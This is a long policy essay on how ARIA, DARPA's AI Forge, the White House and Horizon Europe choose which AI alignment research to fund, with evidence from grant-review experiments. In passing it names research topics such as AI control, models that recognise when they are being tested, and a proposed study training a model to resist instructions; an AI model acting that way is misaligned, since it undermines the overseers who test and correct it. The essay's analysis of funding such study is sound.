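Of 17 theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, 12 have leaders at universities. The other five went to two independent researchers (David Corfield and Matteo Capucci), Topos Research UK, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit. In NSF's programme, none of the 20 known awards went to people outside universities.

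ALTER's project is the clearest case of alignment research by a nonacademic safety organisation. Its leader, Vanessa Kosoy, uses the theory of machine learning to study what it would take to align an idealised agent. The hypothetical nonprofit wanted to do similar work before it rewrote its proposal for NSF. A director who already knew the alignment literature could understand the purpose of such work. ARIA now lists six of the 17 projects as closed, including ALTER's, which may mean only that its contract ended as scheduled.

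For proposals that fit the thesis, a specialist director seems to reduce expertise mismatch. But at least six of the 17 project titles refer to category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. A typical panel of formal methods researchers would probably not have chosen so many. The concentration has a technical reason, since category theory suits languages in which people can build large models from smaller ones, but it was Dalrymple who had decided that ARIA wanted such languages.

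A good alignment proposal had little chance at ARIA if it fell outside the programme's thesis. A researcher with a perfect track record and an excellent idea for studying deception in language models could still have had nothing to offer a programme on proof certificates. The programme director could understand such a proposal perfectly and still have no use for it, whereas the worry at NSF was that a reviewer might misunderstand it.

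That may not matter if a country has several directors who disagree with one another. One could fund work on formal guarantees, another on interpretability and a third on AI control, and an applicant rejected by one could try another. If a single director covers the whole subject, the range of approaches funded depends on whom the agency hired.

### The cancelled £18 million award

ARIA had planned to spend £18 million, almost a third of the budget, on a single nonprofit that would develop the machine learning side of the plan. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call*, the winner would have worked throughout 2026 and 2027.

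In November 2025 ARIA dropped this part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the most advanced AI systems had improved faster than expected. He thought broadening the mathematical toolkit would now do more good than building specialised AI systems to use it.

This is the best example of what a funder gains by trusting one official. General-purpose systems might have overtaken a specialised one by the time it was ready, and ARIA could act on that risk before it had spent most of the £18 million. ARIA's awards for the software platform, which it expected to total £14.2 million across three to six teams, also allowed it to decide after a year whether to continue.

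However, the cancellation removed what would have been by far the largest public award to a nonprofit in any of the programmes described so far. The competing teams had spent months on the plan, and a change in the director's judgement was enough to end it.

Dalrymple left the role in spring 2026, after almost three years, and was succeeded by Nora Ammann, who had helped to shape the programme from the start. ARIA (2026) described the handover as part of its design, since it wants programmes to continue after their founders leave. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann set out how the thinking had changed. The programme is now turning towards cybersecurity, and ARIA has also mentioned microelectronics as a likely early use.

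The new direction makes it easier to tell whether the programme is working. If researchers prove that a piece of software has no flaw of a certain kind, and an attacker then finds one, the researchers will soon know that the proof or the model was wrong. It is less clear that this is still alignment research. Verified software would limit the damage a misaligned AI system could do by hacking, but would not change the system's goals.

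### AI Forge and its 15 challenges

AI Forge is also meant to move quickly, but here a group of institutions chose the direction. DARPA and NSF developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing advanced AI. It has 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas:

- interpretability, which covers explaining why an AI system behaved as it did, including systems that act over many steps;
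- control, which covers keeping systems within limits, correcting them when they stray, and predicting how they will behave in use;
- adversarial robustness, which covers keeping systems reliable when someone is deliberately attacking them.

The challenges include a good deal of alignment research. DARPA's *Critical AI Challenges for National Security* lists goal misgeneralisation and models that recognise when someone is testing them among the problems to solve. DARPA also wants to lay the groundwork for human control over more capable future systems. A third of the challenges involve securing systems against adversaries, research that NSF's earlier programme had excluded.

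The Trump administration had already chosen the three areas in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. At a workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials agreed on the challenges within those areas. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the plan. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no university researchers or safety nonprofits.

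In AI Forge, companies and agencies first agreed on what was worth studying, although supporters of DARPA praise it for avoiding decisions by consensus. A researcher who thinks the companies have misunderstood the problem must still fit a proposal to one of the listed challenges. DARPA plans to revisit the list every six months and could then add neglected topics.

DARPA tells the companies that taking part in AI Forge will let them use the talents of leading academics, build credibility in national security, and help shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified. Companies will probably support research that makes their products safe enough for military customers, but they have less reason to support research that might show a product should not be used at all.

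### From one abstract to pitch day

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) gave universities three weeks in June to describe their capabilities, and nearly 130 replied. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the competition's administration. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the programme's website, sets out the procedure:

1. A university sends Riverside Research an abstract of up to five pages, with CVs and supporting forms.
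2. The Governing Council chooses which teams to invite to Pitch Day, where they present their plans in person or by video.
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates their contracts.
4. Each team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

The council's members do not seem to be public, but they probably come from the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists. All of these except NSF and CAISI work in defence or intelligence. DARPA says companies and universities will also be represented in the wider forum that funds and guides the research, so company staff could have a say in the awards too. GovSignals also mentions a technical review but does not say who does it.

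Members of a council drawn from the sponsors could still lack the expertise to judge some proposals. A navy official responsible for AI may know what sailors need from an explanation of a model's behaviour but know little about whether a proposed method could provide it. CAISI's staff who test advanced models would be better placed to judge that. Unlike a written review, a pitch lets the council ask about anything it has not understood, but it also gives confident speakers an advantage.

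Only US universities and military academies may lead a project. The invented nonprofit in California could join a university's team as a subcontractor if Riverside Research approved, but it could not submit its own idea. National laboratories cannot take part at all. Lead investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents, and any other foreign participant needs approval before the pitch stage. A programme with military sponsors has an obvious reason to vet people, but that hardly explains why American nonprofits cannot lead projects.

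Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle. If several arrive, Riverside Research forwards the first that meets the requirements. A university with four strong alignment groups must choose among them before the council sees anything, and an administrator must sign a letter endorsing the choice. The university's research office is in effect the first reviewer, and it may well favour a famous professor over an unusual idea. If the 20 best proposals in the country came from five universities, at most five could compete, although researchers can still join teams led from elsewhere.

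Projects in the first cycle could cost up to $1.5 million, with computing paid for separately. That is generous for a year's work. But teams must have something to demonstrate after 12 months, and that requirement suits a new monitoring tool much better than an attempt to define what it means for an AI system to accept correction.

AI Forge's first cycle had closed by late August 2026, when GovSignals still showed no active projects. No winners seem to have been announced by early December. It is too early to say whether the council favours particular kinds of research or whether AI Forge makes awards quickly.

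| | Safeguarded AI | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the research questions | The programme director | AI companies and government officials |
| Who judges proposals | The director and at least three other experts | The Governing Council, with a technical review |
| Who can lead a project | Individuals, universities, companies and charities | US universities and military academies |
| First written proposal | Up to four pages (theory call) | Up to five pages, plus forms |
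| How the direction changes | The director revises the thesis | The sponsors revisit the challenges every six months |

Safeguarded AI has taken the greater intellectual risk by paying for abstract mathematics with no early product, some of it done by people without a university post. AI Forge covers more kinds of safety research but is open to a narrower range of applicants. Both also have weaknesses in independence. ARIA's choices depend heavily on one person, though that person does not sell AI systems or hold a military command. AI Forge spreads the choice over more people, but most of them probably work for organisations that want to use the results.

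### The White House case against consensus review

In July 2026 the White House proposed giving officials more of this kind of discretion across American science. Kratsios (2026), President Trump's science adviser, argues in *Science*, a report to the president, that peer review can tell good research from bad but has trouble telling the exceptional from the good. Reviewers of the same proposal often disagree, and this matters most when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten. Kratsios thinks panels then choose the least divisive ideas, a claim researchers have tested in experiments.

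He also blames incentives. Officials may have to explain a failed project to Congress, but nobody blames them for rejecting a breakthrough. If a panel made the decision, officials can attribute it to "the scientific community". He prefers the model used by DARPA, whose program managers have much the same role as ARIA's programme directors. He credits this model with GPS, the internet, stealth aircraft and autonomous vehicles, and wants other agencies to hire talented program officers and give them more freedom.

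His other suggestions include:

- golden tickets, which let one reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject;
- fast grants, such as a private scheme that took 30-minute applications and made decisions within 48 hours;
- regranting, in which an agency gives researchers money to pass on to others;
- long grants to outstanding people, with few conditions on what they study.

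On the same day, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, sent federal agencies a memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026). It is milder than the report's summary, which urges agencies to "move beyond consensus-driven peer review". The memorandum tells them to "supplement" such review, and accepts that peer review "excels at advancing established lines of inquiry". It also tells agencies to follow their conflict-of-interest policies strictly when they try new methods. Agencies with at least $3 billion a year for research had 90 days, until 19 October, to submit a plan.

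Some of this would help early-stage alignment research. The four invented readers from the first section scored the nonprofit's proposal 5, 6, 7 and 2, where lower is better. If they sat on one panel, the average would be 5 and the panel would not discuss the proposal. With a golden ticket, the conceptual alignment reviewer could save it alone. But the ticket only helps if someone on the panel understands the idea well enough to champion it. If one reviewer in ten is a specialist and an agency draws three at random, 73 percent of panels will have no specialist, so agencies would still need to look for better reviewers.

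Long grants to outstanding people could make it harder for newcomers to get funded, because the funder has to pick people by their track record. Kratsios cites a study of biologists with long, flexible support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, who produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similar scientists with federal grants. By contrast, the Danish foundation whose golden tickets he praises hides applicants' careers from reviewers.

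The evidence from DARPA is also weaker than its list of inventions suggests, because the list doesn't show how many projects failed or what a panel would have funded with the same money. DARPA also often works on things that visibly succeed or fail, so a program manager who backs the wrong aircraft design will find out when it doesn't fly. Alignment research often lacks that kind of feedback, as Wentworth complained.

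Kratsios wants each science agency to set up a unit that runs controlled experiments on the agency's methods. For example, program managers in different branches of military research could be given different amounts of discretion and their results compared. An agency could do the same with alignment proposals, though it would first need an agreed measure of success.

### What the critics fear

Many objections concern who would use the new discretion. Eos, a science news magazine, quotes Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who thinks the report fits a wider effort to empower political appointees. She notes that the report does not mention protections for scientific independence. Jeremy Berg, a former director of an NIH institute, said the administration was trying to turn research funding into "a venture capital model". Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist who sat on NSF's governing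 board until the administration dissolved it, thinks the plan would underinvest in expert peer review.

They have some reason for suspicion. Kratsios writes that federal support for science must be politically accountable, and that only bodies answerable to the political process can set its priorities. He also says scientists should be free to design their own research within those priorities. But the budget office's proposed rule on grants would let political appointees block individual grants, and an appointee with that power can use the priorities to reject almost anything. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reports that Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, also objected to the appointees' review.

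The day after the report came out, Democrats at a congressional hearing asked whether Kratsios's office was already interfering with NSF's awards. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Kratsios denied his office reviewed individual grants. Representative George Whitesides said his own office had information to the contrary. NSF did not answer McKenzie's question about whether political appointees were involved.

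Critics also distrust the plan because of the accompanying budget. The administration has proposed cutting NSF's funding by 53 percent in fiscal year 2027, according to Eos. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, expects officials to use the report to justify further cuts to the agencies' budgets and staff. Program officers with more freedom will need time to read proposals and find unusual applicants, and staff cuts would leave them with less time for both.

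Some people outside the government are hostile to the report, but the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called it "a timely, constructive contribution" in *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?*. People had been asking for many of these reforms long before this administration took them up.

The critics' main fear applies especially to alignment research, because governments disagree so much about how serious the risks are. A director who takes the risks seriously can fund work that no ordinary panel would understand, but a successor who thinks they are science fiction could end that work just as quickly. A rejected applicant would have no panel scores to cite. ARIA's change of director did not test this, because Ammann had helped to shape the programme she took over.

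## Horizon Europe: published reviewer names and the cost of applying

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, relies on outside experts who volunteer to review proposals, whereas ARIA and AI Forge leave the choice of projects to a few people. Horizon Europe publishes its reviewers' names. Its budget is €95.5 billion, according to *Navigating Horizon Europe*, an event notice from LISA, a London hub for AI safety researchers. Some people in AI safety think the field's organisations miss out on EU money mainly because they seldom apply.

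### How the Commission finds and uses evaluators

People who want to evaluate proposals register in a central database, which the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) keeps open until the end of 2027. Officials choose evaluators from it as needed. According to Fraile Ramos's *How to become an evaluator for Horizon Europe* (2025), they first look for people who know the subject and have no conflict of interest, then try to balance skills, countries and gender. At least a quarter of the experts they appoint each year must not have evaluated Horizon Europe proposals in the past three years.

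An alignment researcher at a nonprofit can therefore join the reviewer pool without having applied for a grant, and the newcomer rule gives officials a reason to choose them. If few such researchers register, officials have limited room to recruit others. The programme's founding regulation, in the version on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, lets them appoint someone from outside the pool only in exceptional cases, when they have found nobody suitable in it. An official who considers any machine learning researcher suitable could not use this exception to bring in an alignment researcher.

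At least three experts read each proposal. They score it from 0 to 5 on each criterion, as UKRO (2023), a British office that advises on EU research funding, explains. Most calls use three criteria, which the Estonian Research Council's *Evaluation criteria as expounded in the briefing slides* (2024) and the Israel Innovation Authority's *Evaluation process* describe in more detail:

- excellence, which covers clear objectives, sound methods and ambition beyond existing work;
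- impact, which covers a believable path to the outcomes that the call asks for, and plans to get the results used;
- quality and efficiency of implementation, which covers the work plan, the budget, the risks and the capacity of each participant.

After writing separate reports, the experts meet to agree first on comments, then on scores. An EU official usually moderates. According to Fraile Ramos's slides, the experts should explore outlying opinions, which "might be as valid as others". A panel then compares all the proposals in the call and settles any remaining disagreement.

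At NIH, one reviewer who likes a proposal improves its average score even if no one else is persuaded. In a Horizon consensus meeting, the conceptual alignment reviewer from the first section would have to persuade the other three or leave a minority view for the panel to settle. That reviewer might save the proposal by explaining why spending six months on a definition is not a slow start, but three sceptical colleagues could also persuade the reviewer to accept a lower score.

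Evaluators must judge a proposal as it stands and may not recommend changes. UK AISI's research sponsors, by contrast, spent weeks helping shortlisted applicants fix problems in their plans.

Small deductions matter because many proposals are good enough to fund. DevelopmentAid's *Horizon Europe (2021–2027)* reproduces the results of a 2024 topic unrelated to AI. Of 49 proposals, 34 passed the quality threshold of 10 points out of 15, but the Commission chose only ten for funding and put five on a reserve list. The funding line was 13 points. A conceptual alignment proposal with 5 for excellence, 4 for implementation and 3 for impact would have passed the threshold with 12 points but received no funding.

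### What the lists of names can show

The regulation requires the Commission, or the agency running a call, to publish the names and areas of expertise of its outside evaluators at least once a year. *List of expert evaluators for Horizon Europe 2021 published*, from the German advice service NKS MSC, reports the release of the first Horizon Europe list. Ideal-ist's *H2020 evaluators* points to the previous programme's lists for 2014 to 2018, sorted by pillar, theme and country. For expert contracts above €15,000, the EU also publishes the amount and the expert's address or region. *List of expert contracts 2021*, from the EU innovation institute EIT, contains one name, with a payment of €19,800.

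The regulation does not require the lists to show which call each person worked on. The European Commission's standard briefing for evaluators, *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), also forbids them to name their fellow experts. Readers of the lists can therefore only infer who sat on any one panel.

A study of the pool would still be worth doing, and no well-known one exists for Horizon's AI calls. Researchers could match the names on each year's list to publications and count how many evaluators work on machine learning, fairness, formal methods, control theory or alignment. They could also count how many work outside universities and check whether the mix changed after chatbots became popular. The listed areas of expertise would not be enough on their own, since "artificial intelligence" would describe all four readers from the first section.

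The results would be much stronger evidence that specialists were absent than that any sat on a particular panel. Suppose a year's list includes 600 people who work on AI, six of whom have published on alignment, and a call on trustworthy AI used 30 of the 600. If officials had picked the 30 at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would be about 27 percent. Officials don't pick at random, so the true chance could be almost anything. But if nobody on the list had published on alignment, no outside expert with that background judged any Horizon proposal that year.

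A full answer would need the evaluators' names for each call. The Commission could publish them a year or two late, to protect evaluators from angry applicants while the result is recent. It could instead publish only the number of evaluators from each field, which would identify nobody if the panel were large enough.

### A small nonprofit in a three-country consortium

According to LISA, the subjects of Horizon's 2026–2027 calls include trustworthy AI, "evaluation and safety tooling" and next-generation AI agents. Evaluation and safety tooling is the closest match for the invented nonprofit, now based in Berlin.

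The wording of a call matters because evaluators are allowed to judge proposals only against the call and the official criteria. The version the nonprofit rewrote for NSF would fit "tooling" well, since it produces an automated test and a monitor that detects resistance. The original conceptual plan produces no tool, so evaluators might have to mark it down on impact even if they gave it full marks for ambition.

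Since the 2025 calls, evaluators assess whether a project's AI systems are technically robust only if the call requires it. Previously, they assessed this in relevant calls for any AI system that a project used or developed, and robustness included being reliable and having a fallback plan. The change helps the rewritten version, because the earlier assessment could have been awkward for a team that deliberately trains one model to resist instructions.

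The nonprofit also needs partners. Unless a call provides otherwise, a consortium must include at least three independent organisations in three different countries. One must be in an EU member state, and the others can be in member states or in associated countries, which include the UK. The Berlin team could join a Dutch university and a British laboratory. A Californian alignment group could also take part but would normally have to pay its own costs.

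A three-person organisation may not have the contacts to find those partners, and each partner will want the project to include its own research, so the conceptual question could end up as one work package among six. The nonprofit would also share the risk of a partner failing to do its work, because the others must normally complete that work without extra money.

Once a consortium has won, however, the terms are fairly kind to small organisations:

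- Horizon can pay all of a nonprofit's eligible costs, plus a flat 25 percent of most direct costs for overheads. On €320,000 of direct costs, that would make €400,000.
- It pays part of the grant in advance, whereas UK AISI paid in arrears. It holds back 5 percent, or €20,000 in this example, as insurance until the final payment.
- Officials normally check the finances only of the organisation leading the consortium, and only if the grant is at least €500,000.

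The European Research Council, which is part of Horizon Europe, is a better option for conceptual researchers. It judges proposals for its frontier research grants on excellence alone and requires only one host organisation. The nonprofit would not need a three-country consortium or a case for impact, but it would still need evaluators who could tell whether its idea was good.

The Commission also buys AI safety work through tenders, in which bidders compete to supply a service that the buyer has specified. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, described a tender for testing the safety of large AI models in six areas. Organisations could bid for each area separately, at an average of about €1.5 million. This suits groups that already build tests for dangerous abilities better than groups still researching what should be tested, which don't yet have a service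 to sell.

### "We're not applying"

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, thought the field's main problem was simply that "we're not applying." In SamuelK's view, the same consultancies win AI tenders by default because they know the paperwork, although most know little about the issues. SamuelK offered safety organisations free help with their bids.

SamuelK sees many tenders and so is well placed to notice who wins them, but gave no count of bids from safety organisations and has a business interest in more people bidding. At least one safety nonprofit has since become involved in EU work. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports that FAR.AI is building evaluations for a consortium that works for the EU AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most capable models.

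*AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, a LessWrong post written in a private capacity and online by early February 2026, argues that philanthropy cannot pay for the growth that alignment research needs. The author predicts that governments will soon put much more money into AI safety without knowing what to fund, and that well-connected nonprofits will acquire just enough apparent expertise to capture most of it. The author expects these nonprofits to propose projects such as testing AI for biases or teaching people about misuse. The post's main argument is that if officials see only those applications at first, they will learn to regard them as normal, and later alignment proposals will look strange.

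The post offers no evidence that early applications shape officials' tastes in this way. Horizon's rules make this unlikely within a single evaluation, since many evaluators are new each year and they are not allowed to compare a proposal with what the Commission funded before. Past projects could still influence later rounds, because officials write new calls partly with those projects in mind and researchers who have won grants may register as evaluators. Dori-Hacohen's account of how NSF chose disinformation as a topic also suggests that officials respond to what researchers send them. Checking whether the wording of later calls is closer to that of earlier winning proposals than to that of losing ones would test the claim, but only the Commission has the losing proposals.

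The author also assumes that projects on bias do little for safety. A fairness researcher would reply that these systems already harm people, and that alignment researchers want to define "good funding" to suit themselves. The precedent argument supports either side equally well, because whichever community applies first will come to seem normal.

The author recruited Joseph Ambrosio Pagaran to assemble consortia and do most of the writing, to reduce the burden on researchers. Pagaran had won Horizon funding in other fields after an unsuccessful attempt. The author admits that teams might end up doing whatever the government asked for, but trusts lead researchers and the organisers' screening to prevent it. Habryka's contacts, who regretted taking government money, might doubt that these safeguards are enough.

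### What an application costs

The post describes academics filling out 70-page forms in teams of 12, and says Horizon applicants sometimes wait a year for an answer. Under the regulation, the Commission normally has five months from the deadline for full proposals to tell applicants the result, and eight months to sign the grant agreement. A year is plausible if it includes the time spent finding partners and writing the proposal.

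The post cites two studies of how long proposals take to prepare, without naming them. The first is evidently by Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), who surveyed applicants to Australia's main funder of medical research. New proposals took an average of 38 working days and resubmitted ones 28, for an overall average of 34. Herbert and colleagues estimated that researchers had spent 550 working years on the 3,727 proposals in one annual round. The other study, by Ted von Hippel and Courtney von Hippel (2015), surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in the United States. An average proposal took 116 hours of the lead researcher's time and 55 hours of co-investigators' time, or about 21 eight-hour days in all.

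Both studies relied on what researchers remembered, and neither covered Horizon, where coordinating across three countries probably adds to the work. Both found that spending longer on a proposal did not make it more likely to succeed, so a small team may be able to spend less time applying without hurting its chances.

Applying takes up a much larger share of a small organisation's time than a university's. At 34 days per proposal and a success rate of one in five, an organisation spends 170 working days for each grant it wins, about a quarter of a three-person nonprofit's working year. A university can spread this work over hundreds of researchers and has staff who know the forms. A nonprofit that joins someone else's consortium writes much less but has less say over the research.

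The Alignment Project's popularity fits this explanation, since its first form was short and applicants needed no partners. But UK AISI also promised that reviewers would know the subject, so it's unclear from the number of applications whether researchers had been avoiding the paperwork or the reviewers.

### Separating those who lost from those who never applied

The Commission must publish the number of proposals for each call, their average score, and the shares above and below the quality threshold. That is more than NSF released about Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but it does not show how many proposals involved an AI safety organisation. Commission staff could count these by checking a list of, say, 50 such organisations against their records, then release only the totals.

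Separate scores for the three criteria would make those totals much more useful, because they could show where the organisations lost.

| What the records might show | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Hardly any proposals include a safety organisation | They did not apply |
| Officials reject many of their proposals as ineligible | The consortium rule or another formal rule stopped them |
| Good scores for excellence, poor ones for implementation | Evaluators doubted the team's capacity or track record |
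| Good scores for excellence, poor ones for impact | The research did not offer what the call asked for |
| Poor scores for excellence | The ideas were weak, or the evaluators did not understand them |
| Scores above the threshold but below the funding line, as often as for other applicants | There was too little money |

Someone would have to read the proposals and the evaluators' comments to tell whether the ideas were weak or the evaluators didn't understand them. This is easier with Horizon than with UK AISI, because Horizon gives every rejected applicant the reasons. A safety organisation that thinks evaluators misread its work could publish its proposal and their report together, as defenders of academic review have challenged critics to do. An official complaint would not answer the question, because applicants can ask the Commission to review only whether it followed its procedure.

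Even if the records showed that no organisation had applied, the evaluators could still be part of the reason. An organisation that expects an unsympathetic panel may decide that applying isn't worth 34 days of work, and the records can't be used to distinguish it from one that had no interest. The Commission's files contain nothing about proposals that were never submitted, so finding out would require asking organisations which calls they considered, how far they got and why they stopped.

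## Experiments on whether a reviewer's expertise changes the verdict

Testing whether expertise changes the verdict requires giving the same proposals to reviewers with different expertise, because even a funder's complete records would show only what its chosen reviewers decided. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI safety proposals. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on how US agencies deal with AI in their grantmaking, says more research is needed on how to staff reviews of AI applications. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have altered real grant competitions and searched decades of funding records.

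### Outsiders gave the higher scores

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in an American medical school's competition for research ideas on hormone-related diseases. The reviewers were 142 of the school's most published researchers. About a third had published on these diseases, a third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to the subject. Each reviewer scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or see one another's scores.

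Reviewers in this experiment received proposals at random, which matters because funders normally match reviewers to proposals. If specialists usually received the hardest proposals, their scores would be lower even if they judged exactly as outsiders do.

Reviewers who had never published on hormone-related diseases scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. The team also measured each reviewer's distance from a proposal more finely, by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. The most distant reviewers gave scores about one point higher than the closest ones, a fairly large effect given that the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6.

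This is evidence against the simple claim that outsiders judge more harshly than specialists. The effect could even help alignment researchers in a competition. If a funder sends machine learning proposals to specialists and alignment proposals to reviewers who know little about alignment, the alignment proposals should score higher than equally good machine learning proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more flaws. If specialists were instead marking down competitors, the harsher scoring should have been concentrated among reviewers whose own work was closest to the proposal, or been greatest when a proposal close to their work was also highly original. The team found neither pattern.

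However, all 142 reviewers were medical researchers at one school, and they probably had similar ideas about what makes a good medical study. Boudreau and colleagues warn that the distances in their experiment were more like those within a broad science than those between different sciences. A heart specialist may miss the flaws in a proposal about the thyroid, whereas the formal methods reviewer in the first section objected that the alignment proposal promised no theorem. Overlooking details could make a reviewer more lenient, and applying another field's standards could make one harsher, but the experiment tested only the first effect.

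The second result, on novelty, is worse news for early-stage research. The team measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so six new pairs would give it a novelty of about 9 percent. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored poorly. The estimated penalty for the most novel proposal, compared with the least novel, was 2.7 points.

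This estimate is less secure than the first because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. It comes from the 689 scores for which the team could control for features such as the applicant's publications. Highly novel proposals may also be worse on average, in which case their low scores would be fair.

The team found no sign that the penalty for novelty depended on how close the reviewer's expertise was to the subject. If the same is true of alignment, replacing outsiders with specialists would not protect the most unusual proposals from that penalty, and might lower the scores of the rest.

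### Bias and knowledge in the same reviewer

Specialists were harsher when they worked alone and did not know whose proposal they were reading. At NIH, by contrast, reviewers know the applicant's name and meet to discuss the proposal. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants whose work was related to their own, but were also better at judging the quality of those applicants' projects.

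The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, and may differ slightly from the published ones. Li studied 93,558 applications for NIH's main research grant from 1992 to 2005. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Researchers whom many reviewers cite are probably better than average, so their winning more grants would be weak evidence that those reviewers influenced the decision. Li therefore used the fact that permanent members of NIH committees have more influence than temporary members, though the two groups are similarly qualified. Suppose two applicants have each been cited by two committee members, both permanent for the first applicant and both temporary for the second. If the first applicant does better, the likely reason is that the reviewers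 who cited them had more influence.

Li also needed to know how good each project was, including those that NIH rejected. NIH expected so much preliminary work that applicants often published the proposed research even without the grant. For each application, Li searched for papers that the applicant published within a year of the review and whose wording was similar to the application's title, then counted how often other researchers later cited them. The time limit mostly excluded papers that the grant had paid for.

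With these measures, Li could separate bias from information. In simplified form, the chance that NIH funds an application is

*D* = *a* + *bQ* + *cR* + *dRQ*,

where *Q* is the project's quality and *R* is 1 if an influential reviewer is related to the applicant and 0 otherwise. The term *c* measures bias, because it changes the chance by the same amount whatever the quality. The term *d* measures expertise, because it makes the decision depend more strongly on quality.

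To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let *Q* be 0 for an average project, 1 for a good one and −1 for a weak one, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be 25, 4, 1 and 2 percentage points.

| Project | No related reviewer | Related reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 29% | 32% |
| Average | 25% | 26% |
| Weak | 21% | 20% |

The good project gains the most from a related reviewer. The weak one loses slightly, because the reviewer's better judgement outweighs the favouritism.

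In Li's data, each permanent member related to an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation increase in quality. The relationship between quality and success was also more than 50 percent stronger for applicants with at least one related permanent member. Li estimated that treating these applicants like everyone else would lower the quality of the research NIH funds by 2 to 3 percent. The benefit of expertise was therefore only slightly larger than the harm from bias, and Li writes in the published version that it "weakly" dominates.

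Citations are an awkward measure of how well reviewers judge proposals. If one school of thought dominates both a field's committees and its journals, the committees will favour that school, its papers will collect citations, and the reviewers will appear to have judged well. Favouritism may also do harm that citations do not measure. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries that a "clubby" field could discourage people from entering it.

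Li reached the opposite conclusion from Boudreau and colleagues about whether specialists favour research close to their own. Boudreau and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including that NIH reviewers know the applicants' names and decide after a discussion. If the names explain it, a funder could hide them and get the specialists' knowledge with less of their favouritism. Concealing an applicant's identity would be harder in alignment, where a reviewer might recognise an applicant from the idea alone.

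A more recent study supports the view that specialists know more. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) examined 16,636 reviews of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. They used language models to measure how close each proposal was to a reviewer's earlier papers, then followed the funded projects for at least five years. Only specialists' scores predicted a project's later publications, citations and influence outside academia.

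Reviewers who had published in *Science* and *Nature* had more influence on what the foundation funded, but their scores were no better at predicting success. Larks had feared that NSF would rely on this kind of prestige.

Specialists' lowest scores were generally accurate, but the projects they scored highest often did much worse than they had expected. A program officer might therefore take a specialist's objections seriously but want a second opinion when a specialist is enthusiastic.

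The foundation did not assign reviewers at random, and the researchers could observe results only for projects it had funded. They corrected for this statistically, using each reviewer's workload that month. The correction works only if workload affects the funding decision but is unrelated to the proposals' quality.

### How much depends on which reviewers a proposal gets

Even reviewers with similar backgrounds disagree a great deal, so the rejection of a good proposal may be weak evidence that the panel's field affected the decision. Critics of a funder often point to such rejections.

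In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied NIH's procedure and had 43 reviewers judge 25 applications. They concluded that the outcome depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent in turning the number of weaknesses they found into a score, but the scores different reviewers gave for the same number of weaknesses varied.

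Slides by two members of the team, Carnes and Pier (2017), compare reviewers' agreement before and after discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Discussion brought members of the same panel closer to agreement, but it did not lead different panels to the same view of the same applications.

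These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had eventually funded every application in the experiment, some straight away and the others after revision. If all the applications are good, there is little difference in quality for reviewers to agree on. But many close funding decisions are also between good applications. In a later experiment that included proposals NIH had turned down, 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals from a set of 48, and agreement was still low.

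The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The researchers had their analysis plan approved before they ran it. Outside experts whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of a topic disagreed about 15 percent more than ordinary panel members, though the researchers had expected them to agree more.

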